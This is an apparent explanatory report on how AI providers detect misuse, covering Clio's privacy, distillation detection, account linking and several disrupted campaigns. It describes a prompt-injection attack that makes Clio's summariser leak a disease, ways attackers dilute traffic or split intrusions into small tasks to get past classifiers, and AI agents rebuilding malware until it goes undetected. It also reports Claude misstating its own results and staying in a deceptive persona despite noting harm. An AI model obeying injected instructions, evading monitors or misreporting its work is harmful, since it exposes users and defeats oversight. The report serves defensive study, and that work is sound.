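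In an *Appendix* (2026) to that announcement, Anthropic warned that the cluster labels tend to exaggerate harm. The prompt that creates them slightly favours names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to point out problems. Ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one in each. Two runs over the same data also produce different clusters. An investigator who goes on to read the conversations can tolerate exaggerated labels, but they would badly mislead anyone who used the clusters to estimate how common misuse is. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for such estimates.

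### Can someone recover a user's conversation from the clusters?

Tamkin and colleagues measured Clio's privacy by having a model rate 5,000 conversations at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. After the first summary, the share was about 1.5%, and none of the final cluster descriptions received a failing score. The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. This shows that Clio rarely leaks by accident, but not what would happen if someone tried to make it leak.

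Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this attack on their own copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA*. An attacker might know a person's age, sex and one symptom, and want to learn which disease they discussed with the chatbot. The attacker writes a message that mentions those details, so that Clio will place it near the victim's conversation. Hidden instructions in the message tell the summarising model to copy the text unchanged and the naming model to include the disease in the cluster description.

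If Clio drops clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker sends 49 copies. Clio drops the cluster if it contains only these copies, but keeps it if the victim's conversation joins them, and the cluster's description then reveals the disease. The rule that protects small groups thus helps the attacker confirm that someone else is in the cluster.

The researchers mixed 100 invented medical conversations, one at a time, into 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One version of the attack guesses only when it has found a matching cluster, and nearly all of its guesses were right. It recovered the disease in 65% of cases when Clio ran on Qwen, a Chinese model family, and in 17% when Clio ran on Claude, for which Anthropic had written the prompts. The attack also succeeded less often as the dataset grew. When Clio ran on Claude and the attacker knew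 five symptoms, the attack succeeded in 26% of cases among 1,000 conversations but only 2% among 100,000.

Clio's auditing model approved all 163 of the leaking clusters that the researchers showed it and gave more than half of them the top privacy score. Its reasoning was that age, sex and common symptoms do not identify anyone. But an attacker who already knows some of these details can learn the rest, even though each is harmless on its own. The model's 98% accuracy came from a test on private information that the researchers had inserted, such as names, addresses and financial details, which is much easier to recognise.

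Anthropic also had a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London examine the clusters from the three outside studies. In two weeks, the lab could not identify any user, but it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description included distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. It considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker would not know a study's timing or questions, and the messages would have to get through random sampling and human review.

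Annamalai and colleagues were not persuaded. They pointed out that an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's design in advance, and that the auditors had not considered this combination of access and motive. Sampling would still make an attack difficult. If a study used one conversation in every 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the sample, and the victim's own conversation would have only a one-in-1,000 chance of being included. Sparse sampling therefore protects a particular person well, and the redaction and auditing that Anthropic designed for this purpose contribute little.

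### Privacy with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy offers a different kind of protection. It limits how much any one conversation can affect what a provider publishes, usually by adding random noise. A procedure M has this property if

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here x and x′ are two sets of conversations that differ by a single conversation, E is any set of possible results, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. The smaller ε is, the less a reader of the results can learn about whether a given conversation was included, whatever else the reader knows. Tamkin and colleagues had thought this guarantee would be difficult to give for rich written descriptions.

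*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that guarantees privacy by restricting the information used to describe clusters of conversations. The system groups conversations with a noisy version of k-means and drops clusters whose noisy size falls below a threshold. For each conversation in a sample from each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the cluster's description from the most frequent keywords alone. That model never receives a conversation or a summary of one, so the guarantee holds even if the language models fail to remove private details.

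Stronger privacy protection makes Urania's results less detailed. With no noise, Urania captured about 91% of the topics that a simplified copy of Clio found in the same data. The share was 72% at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strongest, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The copy of Clio labelled the cluster as Russian language support, and Urania labelled it "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model judge preferred Urania's summaries in 62–70% of comparisons, but it rated both tools' summaries below 1.4 out of 5 on average, so the preference means little.

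Even the strongest setting's formal guarantee is not very strict. Its steps use a total ε of 5, so including one conversation could make some result up to about 150 times as likely. At the weakest setting, ε is 17 and the factor is about 24 million. These are worst cases, and a system may leak much less in practice. The Google team tested whether a simple detector could tell if the data included one sensitive conversation. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy of Clio, where 0.5 is guessing. The test was too weak to separate the two systems by much.

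Annamalai and colleagues' attack gives better evidence. With the Claude models, every disease the attack named from Clio's output was correct. Against Urania, only 48% were correct with ε at 25, because the noise sometimes inserted the wrong disease, and 65% were correct with ε at 50. Urania's guarantee covers single conversations, so it weakens for someone who has had many.

Google has since used Urania to study what people ask its image tools to do, as it reports in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026). The method suits published studies of common uses but is poorly suited to finding unexpected misuse, because the noise hides anything that appears in only a handful of conversations, and a fixed list of keywords may not include a word for a new scheme. Even a spam network large enough to be detected despite the noise might get a label that nobody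 would think to investigate. Providers looking for abuse therefore have to examine more revealing data and restrict who sees it.

### Testing a window of traffic

A provider may want to detect changes in its traffic before it knows what to look for. In a distillation campaign, for example, someone sends a model large numbers of queries, against the provider's terms, and trains another model on the answers. Each query may be an ordinary question about medicine or a passage of Wikipedia, so a classifier has nothing to flag. But the queries as a group may differ from what customers normally send.

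Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model*, tested whether that difference is detectable. They took a window of 1,500 queries, turned each into an embedding and compared the window with a batch of known harmless queries. Their measure was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistic for judging whether two samples come from the same source:

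MMD²(X, Y) = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The function k measures how similar two embeddings are, and is close to 1 when they nearly coincide and close to 0 when they are far apart. The first average covers pairs of different queries within X, the second pairs within Y, and the third pairs with one query from each. The result is close to zero if X and Y come from the same source, because queries are then as similar across the batches as within them. It is larger if queries resemble others in their own batch more than those in the other batch.

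The researchers set the threshold using only harmless traffic. They scored 1,000 pairs of harmless batches against each other and took the score that 95% of the pairs stayed below. They then scored each new window against 20 harmless batches and flagged it if the average was above the threshold. This flagged 0.3% of harmless windows, not the 5% that the threshold alone would suggest, probably because an average over 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

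The test covered 14 combinations of hostile and harmless queries. The detector caught every window that was at least 25% hostile, 93.7% of those that were 10% hostile and 59.0% of those that were 5% hostile. A competing method, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic, caught 70.5% of the windows that were 5% hostile but also flagged 14.2% of harmless windows. A service with 100 million queries a day would fill about 67,000 windows of 1,500 queries each. At the false alarm rates in the test, the detector would raise about 200 false alarms a day and the competing method about 9,500, and someone would have to look into the 1,500 queries behind each one.

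Production traffic would probably cause more false alarms than that. The harmless queries in each combination came from a single public dataset, often a narrow one such as film reviews, and the same dataset was used to set the threshold and build the harmless test windows. Real traffic is more varied, and the test, like any anomaly detector, would also flag harmless changes in it.

### Why mixing hides an attack

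The fall in detection between 10% and 5% follows from the mathematics. The similarity function k corresponds to a way of placing each query as a point in a larger space, and MMD² is the squared distance between the average points of two sources. Let m be the average point for harmless queries and h the average for hostile ones. If a share a of a window is hostile, its average point is

(1 − a)m + ah

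Subtracting m gives the window's distance from harmless traffic:

(1 − a)m + ah − m = a(h − m)

Squaring this gives

MMD²(window, harmless) = a² × MMD²(hostile, harmless)

A window that is 10% hostile therefore has 1% of the signal of an entirely hostile one. At 5% hostile the figure is 0.25%, and at 1% it is 0.01%.

The signal has to stand out from random variation between harmless batches, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries in a window. Whether the test works should therefore depend on a²n. Liu, Guo and Dong report results for different window sizes on five of their 14 combinations, and these fit the prediction well.

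| Queries in window (n) | Hostile share (a) | a²n | Hostile windows detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 15 | 93.6% |

By this rule, if an attacker halves their share of the traffic, the provider needs windows four times as large. To detect a 1% share as reliably as the test detects a 10% share with 1,500 queries, a provider would need about 150,000 queries. For a 0.1% share, it would need 15 million. Windows that large would also pick up small shifts in honest use, which do not average out as random variation does.

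Lowering the threshold from the 95th percentile to the 90th helped a little, raising detection at the 5% level from 74.4% to 83.6%, but false alarms rose from zero to 1.6%.

Attackers can also choose queries that look more like normal traffic. In one experiment, this cut detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of the model the attacker trained on the answers also fell, from 76% to 67% on a test of judging film reviews. The experiment covered only two such strategies, and a more determined attacker might lose less accuracy.

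A slow campaign can also contaminate the traffic that the provider uses as its harmless reference. When the researchers made 1% of the reference queries hostile, detection at the 5% level fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made 5% of the reference hostile, the detector missed almost all windows with the same hostile share, because these now looked normal, and it flagged 62.7% of the harmless windows. A provider that recalibrates on last month's traffic can therefore end up with a detector that treats an ongoing attack as normal.

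Testing the queries of linked accounts separately from other traffic avoids much of the dilution. Suppose 150 hostile queries arrive from ten accounts. In a window of 1,500 queries, they make up 10% of the total, and the signal is only 1% as strong as in a fully hostile window. If the provider can tell that the ten accounts belong together and tests their queries alone, the hostile share is 100%. In Liu, Guo and Dong's experiments, the detector caught nearly all such windows, even when they held only 100 queries. Working out which accounts belong together is hard, though, and the text of the queries may not help.

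## How are campaigns spread over many accounts detected?

Providers link accounts mainly through metadata. Accounts that share a payment card, connect from the same network addresses or send synchronised requests probably have one operator, even if their prompts look harmless. Investigators can then examine the linked accounts' requests together, and may try to identify the organisation behind the accounts before closing them.

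### Harm that no single exchange contains

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is legitimate in itself, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. A single query doesn't reveal whether someone is using it to copy a competitor. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks a chatbot to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data, which many ordinary users also do. In a campaign to train a rival model, variations of such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

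Checking one exchange at a time misses other harms for different reasons. A hacker can divide an attack into steps, spread over several exchanges, that would each be routine work for a security tester. A fraud can depend on facts outside the provider's service, such as what an app has told its customers.

The amount of traffic on each account can look ordinary too. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI sent almost 300,000 requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which many casual users exceed. The accounts in use at any moment may have been busier, since not all of them were necessarily active throughout. Even so, a usage limit low enough to stop that traffic would also cut off a large share of honest customers. At the peak of a much larger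 campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests in a day. That is roughly 850 each, more than a person typing questions would send, though a busy programming assistant might send that many.

### How investigators link accounts

Anthropic combined several kinds of evidence to detect the February 2026 campaigns. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic took the timing as a sign of load balancing, in which an operator divides work among accounts to get more done. It also compared network addresses and other request metadata, and received reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

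Prompts can link accounts that share no payment card or address. The accounts in the Alibaba campaign all used one fixed prompt, which let Anthropic treat their traffic as a single coordinated effort (Exame, *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*, 2026). A provider can also keep a record of a banned operator's habits and look for them in new accounts. Anthropic calls one form of this behavioural fingerprinting.

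One shared feature is weak evidence on its own because a large service has so many pairs of accounts. With N accounts, if a fraction p of unrelated pairs share a feature by chance, then:

expected false links = N(N − 1)/2 × p

Suppose a service has a million accounts, and two unrelated accounts share a network address only once in a million pairs. There are about 500 billion pairs, so investigators who linked accounts by address alone would find about 500,000 false links. If they also required a shared payment method, and that coincidence were equally rare and independent of the first, they would expect about 0.5 false links across the whole service.

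Real signals are rarely independent, though. People in one office share an address, a company card, working hours and often a system prompt. If the insurer's claims staff each had a separate account, they would look much like a ring by these measures. Signs of deception, such as false identities or stolen cards, help to distinguish the two, and so does the content. Anthropic lists the hallmarks of distillation as huge volume in a few areas, very repetitive prompts, and subjects that match those most valuable for training a model. It has not published an error rate for its linking, so outsiders can't tell how often it groups honest customers with fraudsters.

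Investigators can link accounts by payment, address and timing without stored text, but they need the text, or a record derived from it, to compare prompts.

### Why a provider may wait before banning

Many of these accounts belong to proxy services, which pass on other people's requests so that the provider sees the proxy's accounts and addresses. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which creates a market for resellers. One proxy network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to notice.

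Linking the accounts in such a network identifies the reseller, but not the reseller's customers. Anthropic later found that some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, the electronics company. In another investigation, into a grant application for poxvirus research, a single account turned out to be a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A program that joins every linked pair of accounts can also group unrelated users. If account A shares an address with B, and B shares a card with C, the program will put A and C in the same group. Within a proxy network, the cards and addresses belong to the reseller, so investigators have to separate its customers by the content of their requests.

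Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious activity on proxy accounts to a specific organisation instead of banning the accounts one at a time. In the case of Alibaba, it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. In May 2026 it closed the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and the operator returned within days. Banning each account as soon as it looks suspicious also shows the operator what the provider can detect. If the provider maps the network first, it can act against all the operator's routes at once and tell other providers whom to look for.

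While a provider waits to ban accounts, the campaign's operator keeps every answer it receives, so how long the provider should wait depends on how much harm the campaign could do. In the espionage case described below, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, presumably because the attackers were inside their victims' networks.

Linking accounts to each other is easier than identifying who runs them. When Anthropic investigated an operation that monitored Chinese dissidents, it had high confidence that two groups of accounts had the same operator, but only medium confidence that the operator was a contractor working for the Chinese government rather than part of the state itself.

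### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. The totals from both reports are below.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
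|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | none |

The increase partly reflects how and when Anthropic counted. In a June 2026 letter to two US senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The September total for May to July is at least 122 million higher. The traffic may have grown enormously after the letter, Anthropic may have linked earlier traffic that it had missed, or both.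 The totals also include exchanges that weren't used to harvest answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected.

Anthropic's evidence for its attributions in February differed between companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, and matched metadata from Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. Moonshot had used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Anthropic was still watching that campaign when it released a new Claude model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. An ordinary business might also switch models quickly, but the switch adds to the other evidence.

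Someone could forge metadata to frame a competitor, but it seems unlikely that anyone would run 3.4 million exchanges to do so. Middlemen are a more likely source of error. If a contractor or data vendor ran the accounts, a company might have received the answers without controlling the fraud. Anthropic attributes the largest campaign to "operators affiliated with Alibaba", which allows for this possibility.

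Some newer methods make the traffic look normal. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded requests from users of its own Kimi models to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with some of its users' requests. These queries came from people doing real work, so they lacked the repetition that exposed the February campaigns. The traffic-window test, which looks for queries that differ from normal ones, would probably find little in them unless the provider had already separated out the proxy accounts.

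Because of the forwarding, Anthropic also received the private data of people who had never chosen to use Claude. One Kimi user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Other forwarded requests contained working passwords and internal company code. One privacy drawback of keeping the logs is that investigating a proxy network can expose a good deal about its unwitting users.

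Account linking cannot detect a company that buys transcripts, because the buyer needs no accounts to collect them. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on exchanges with Claude that it bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their own users' conversations. Anthropic probably learned of the scheme because SenseTime also used Claude to write the software for it.

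Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect training data. Anthropic may be right, but a reseller could also leave out Chinese models because its customers can get them elsewhere.

### An espionage operation divided into routine tasks

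In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming assistant, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It named the group GTG-1002, after "Generative Threat Group", its label for actors who abuse AI. A handful of the intrusions succeeded (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025).

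The attackers built software that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked, and gave these jobs to separate instances of Claude. Each job seemed legitimate in isolation. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software tracked the whole attack and combined the results, so an instance working on one job didn't have the full plan, and neither would a classifier reading only that job.

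The sustained activity eventually led to detection. Anthropic does not specify which measure led to this, but it describes several that do not depend on the wording of any request. At the peak, the attackers sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second, faster than any person could type. Far more data went into Claude than came out as text, which suggested that Claude was sorting through stolen files rather than writing explanations for someone to read. From the rate and volume of activity, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step.

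A legitimate security firm running automated tests could also work at high speed and send large inputs. The range of targets is better evidence of an attack, because few testers would have permission to break into 30 unrelated organisations in several countries. A provider can see that range only if it links the sessions. Over the following ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

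Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group without setting out its evidence. It published no network addresses, domain names or other technical traces that outside researchers could compare with their own records. Its account of how Claude was used is easier to believe than the attribution, because it is more detailed and rests on Anthropic's own logs. Anthropic also reported that the attackers had to check everything, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

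### Dating apps with hidden chatbots

An app studio based in China used Claude to help build more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human, and to write messages for invented people on them. Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas during two weeks in April 2026. They sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Each person therefore received at most about 94 messages on average, or seven a day, which is normal for a dating app.

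The system prompt resembled one for an ordinary role-play or companion app, which many adults use knowing that they are talking to software. Anthropic sampled the exchanges and found that Claude stayed in character in nearly all of them. It concluded that the deception and how the studio made money from it were "not visible from inside any exchange". Users paid for messages and matches in the apps, not in the exchanges with Claude.

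That conclusion is a little too generous to the safeguards. The studio's instructions told the personas never to say they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through fixed stages of conversation. A reviewer who read those instructions might well have asked more questions, although a role-play app could have innocent reasons for the first two. In a small number of the sampled exchanges, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning might have caught some of those cases.

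Even Anthropic's complete logs would have contained only part of the scheme. The studio also recruited real people, about one for every three AI personas, to appear on video calls and follow users on social media, which made the apps seem authentic. A small model from another provider suggested replies for these workers to send, and a third model made the pictures. Anthropic therefore shared what it had found with the other providers, and with Apple and Google, which run the app stores.

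Most of the studio's accounts came through Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic notes that its general checks for account abuse often shut down such accounts. Those checks can remove an account for fraud without anyone knowing what it was used for. Anthropic went further here, closing the studio's many throwaway organisations and the accounts its employees held directly.

### What OpenAI, Google and the US government have reported

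OpenAI's public accusations became firmer over time. In January 2025 it said that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission to train a rival model, according to Music Business Worldwide. By February 2026 it was telling the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek had consistently tried to distil leading models. It also wrote that most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service. Google described distillation attempts in a 2026 report on threats to its services. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree about the method and largely about its origin, but Anthropic is unusual in giving counts of exchanges and accounts for each company it accuses.

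On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of large-scale distillation since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that DeepSeek's alleged sources included four versions of Claude, five of ChatGPT, two of Gemini, and Grok 4. When a company spreads its queries across providers like this, each provider sees only part of the campaign.

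A provider can sometimes find evidence of an attack on a competitor. Anthropic discovered that Zhipu was using Claude to grade answers about hacking problems that Zhipu was harvesting from another American company's best model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to share information about distillation attempts, although Anthropic has told Congress that more needs to be done to make sharing possible. Shared reports can help a provider find accounts it would have missed. But if one provider marks a network address as suspicious only because another did, its mark isn't independent confirmation.

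### The replies, and doubts about attribution

The accused companies have said very little. None of the six named in the advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. After Anthropic's September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba, which Anthropic accused in June, had not replied to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published its story.

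China's Commerce Ministry replied at more length in a July 2026 statement about Moonshot, objecting that the American claims lacked "any actual evidence" and any legal basis. It pointed to the very short interval between the releases of leading American and Chinese models, apparently to suggest that there was too little time for copying. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, if Anthropic has described it correctly, weakens that argument. The ministry also complained of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that the ministry rejected the accusation outright while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

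Global Times raised the same objection to the September advisory. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, wrote that it provided no evidence, whereas The Next Web considered it unusually specific. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, but the logs that would prove this belong to the American providers. The agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop's paraphrase, that Chinese leaders tacitly encouraged the practice, goes further.

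Critics and accusers both have interests at stake. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of distillation less than three months later. Anthropic competes with the companies it names, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and has asked Congress to penalise them. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic also paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement supports the charge of hypocrisy but has no bearing on who ran the accounts.

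It is less certain how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved a model, and the companies also do their own research. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, that urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection, according to Caixin Global. The signatories were concerned that new rules might be too broad and did not dispute the attributions.

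Mistakes in attribution could also harm people uninvolved in distillation. The US agencies suggested that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to find out.

The accused companies have had no chance to examine the evidence in court. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. In a lawsuit, Anthropic might have to hand over the logs and explain how it linked the accounts.

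## How much misuse does monitoring catch, and how fast?

Nobody outside the providers knows what share of misuse they catch, and the providers probably don't know either, because they can count the abusive accounts they find but not the ones they miss. In some published cases, abuse went on for weeks or months before a provider stopped it. But providers choose which cases to publish, so these may not be typical, and it's hard to interpret them without knowing how each case was found and why the provider published it.

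### How cases get into a threat report

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so the report can't show how common any kind of misuse is. One person running a small fraud from one account is probably far more typical than a studio with 4,700 fake dating personas, but Anthropic has less reason to write about it.

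Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the report gives no broader figures on how much misuse Anthropic detects. A total would be hard to interpret on its own. If a provider banned 10,000 accounts one year and 20,000 the next, misuse might have doubled, or the provider might have become twice as good at finding it. Martin also quotes David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google. Agranovich expected some press coverage to describe what criminals did with Claude without mentioning that Anthropic had found and stopped it. He warned that companies will stop sharing such cases unless someone rewards or requires it.

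Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in the report through outside tips. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led to an account that produced pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about an operator who had returned to OpenAI's service led to an account that was writing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Anthropic's monitoring had apparently missed both accounts before the tips.

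A model can also refuse many of an abuser's requests without stopping the abuse. An Iranian operator spread his work over 16 single-person organisations on Claude's free service. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when he split the work into small tasks across later sessions. He still built a Windows program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots.

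Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no malicious use of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It has some evidence that Fable's safeguards deter abusers. Staff at Zhipu gave up on harvesting Fable's hacking skills and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. But Anthropic could also have found so few cases because people abusing Fable were better at hiding. When abusers move to another company's model, Anthropic's case count falls even if total abuse does not.

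Anthropic once searched a defined body of activity instead of picking out cases, which gives some sense of proportion. It examined 30 days of use associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts in biology, most of them ordinary civilian science. However, the search could cover only activity that Anthropic had already connected to those institutions, so it would have missed a laboratory that reached Claude through an unknown reseller.

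### What 832 banned accounts reveal

Guru and colleagues' study of 832 accounts banned for cyber abuse is more systematic than a set of case reports. Automated safeguards and investigators found the accounts between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics and techniques. They recorded 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

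They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. Traditional cyber risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so that someone who had built working malware but had not yet used it would still get a meaningful score. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

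About 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malware. Fifty-four accounts (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of that gap may be built into the score, since a hacker who is already inside a victim's network has more potential impact. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27), as did the user's technical skill with the rest of the score (0.28).

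The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.5 to nearly 1.3. If the true mix had stayed the same, Anthropic's chance of catching a higher-risk account, relative to a low-risk one, would have had to rise to about two and a half times its earlier level. That seems a lot for six months, so the abuse itself probably became more serious. But Anthropic's safety classifiers also feed into the risk score, so changes to them could have affected both which accounts it caught and how it rated them.

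The two percentages describe the mix of accounts, so they can't show whether the total number of abusers grew. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue. An account that Anthropic closed after one blocked request would leave little to match, so the sample probably overrepresents accounts that stayed active longer. The median account in the sample used 16 techniques, and the median for all banned accounts is probably lower.

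### How long abuse went on

A detection delay runs from the start of the abuse to its discovery. Anthropic's September report rarely gives both dates, but some cases give enough information to estimate a rough duration. The last two rows of the table combine the dates of the activity with the period the report covers.

| Case | What the dates show |
|---|---|
| Suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, using a victim's stolen API key | About three weeks of use |
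| French-speaking hacktivist attacking European political parties | A month of use, all on stolen API keys |
| Researcher planning bird flu experiments from a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude | Several weeks, with thousands of messages |
| Russia-based freelancers building software for a drone swarm | Began in mid-May 2026 and ended by August, so at most about 15 weeks |
| French advertising company running about 70 fake news sites | Active on 11 September 2025 and disrupted no earlier than December, so at least 11 weeks |

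These durations only approximate how long detection took. The thief may have stopped using the stolen key because Anthropic noticed, because the victim cancelled it or because he had finished. The hacktivist switched between stolen keys so that his traffic blended in with their owners' traffic, which would have made it harder to spot. In the bird flu case, a delay mattered less because Anthropic's classifiers had confined the researcher to its weakest models, which provided mostly clerical help.

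In one of the most worrying operations, a Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware. If they were, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic describes how this loop worked but not how long it ran. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the 2025 espionage campaign, but it had already detected the hackers by then, so those ten days are not a detection delay.

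Averaging the durations of known misuse operations would make monitoring look faster than it is. Suppose a provider finds three operations after 5, 20 and 35 days, while a fourth has been running undetected for 200 days. The provider would report an average of 20 days, because it can't include an operation it doesn't know about.

Even a delay of a day can be too long. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A reseller's customer had Claude draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Only a check that runs while the model is answering can stop work that fast. In May 2026, one such check, a classifier, blocked all the requests for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic still had to investigate to find the platform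 behind the requests, which was giving virologists covert access to Claude.

Propaganda often does harm more slowly than data theft. Anthropic says it stopped the French network early, before the sites had built a real audience, although they had published at least 8,913 articles. Eleven weeks may be soon enough to stop a fake newspaper with no readers, but it is far too late if a company's customer records have already been stolen.

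### A false murder tip, sent during a test

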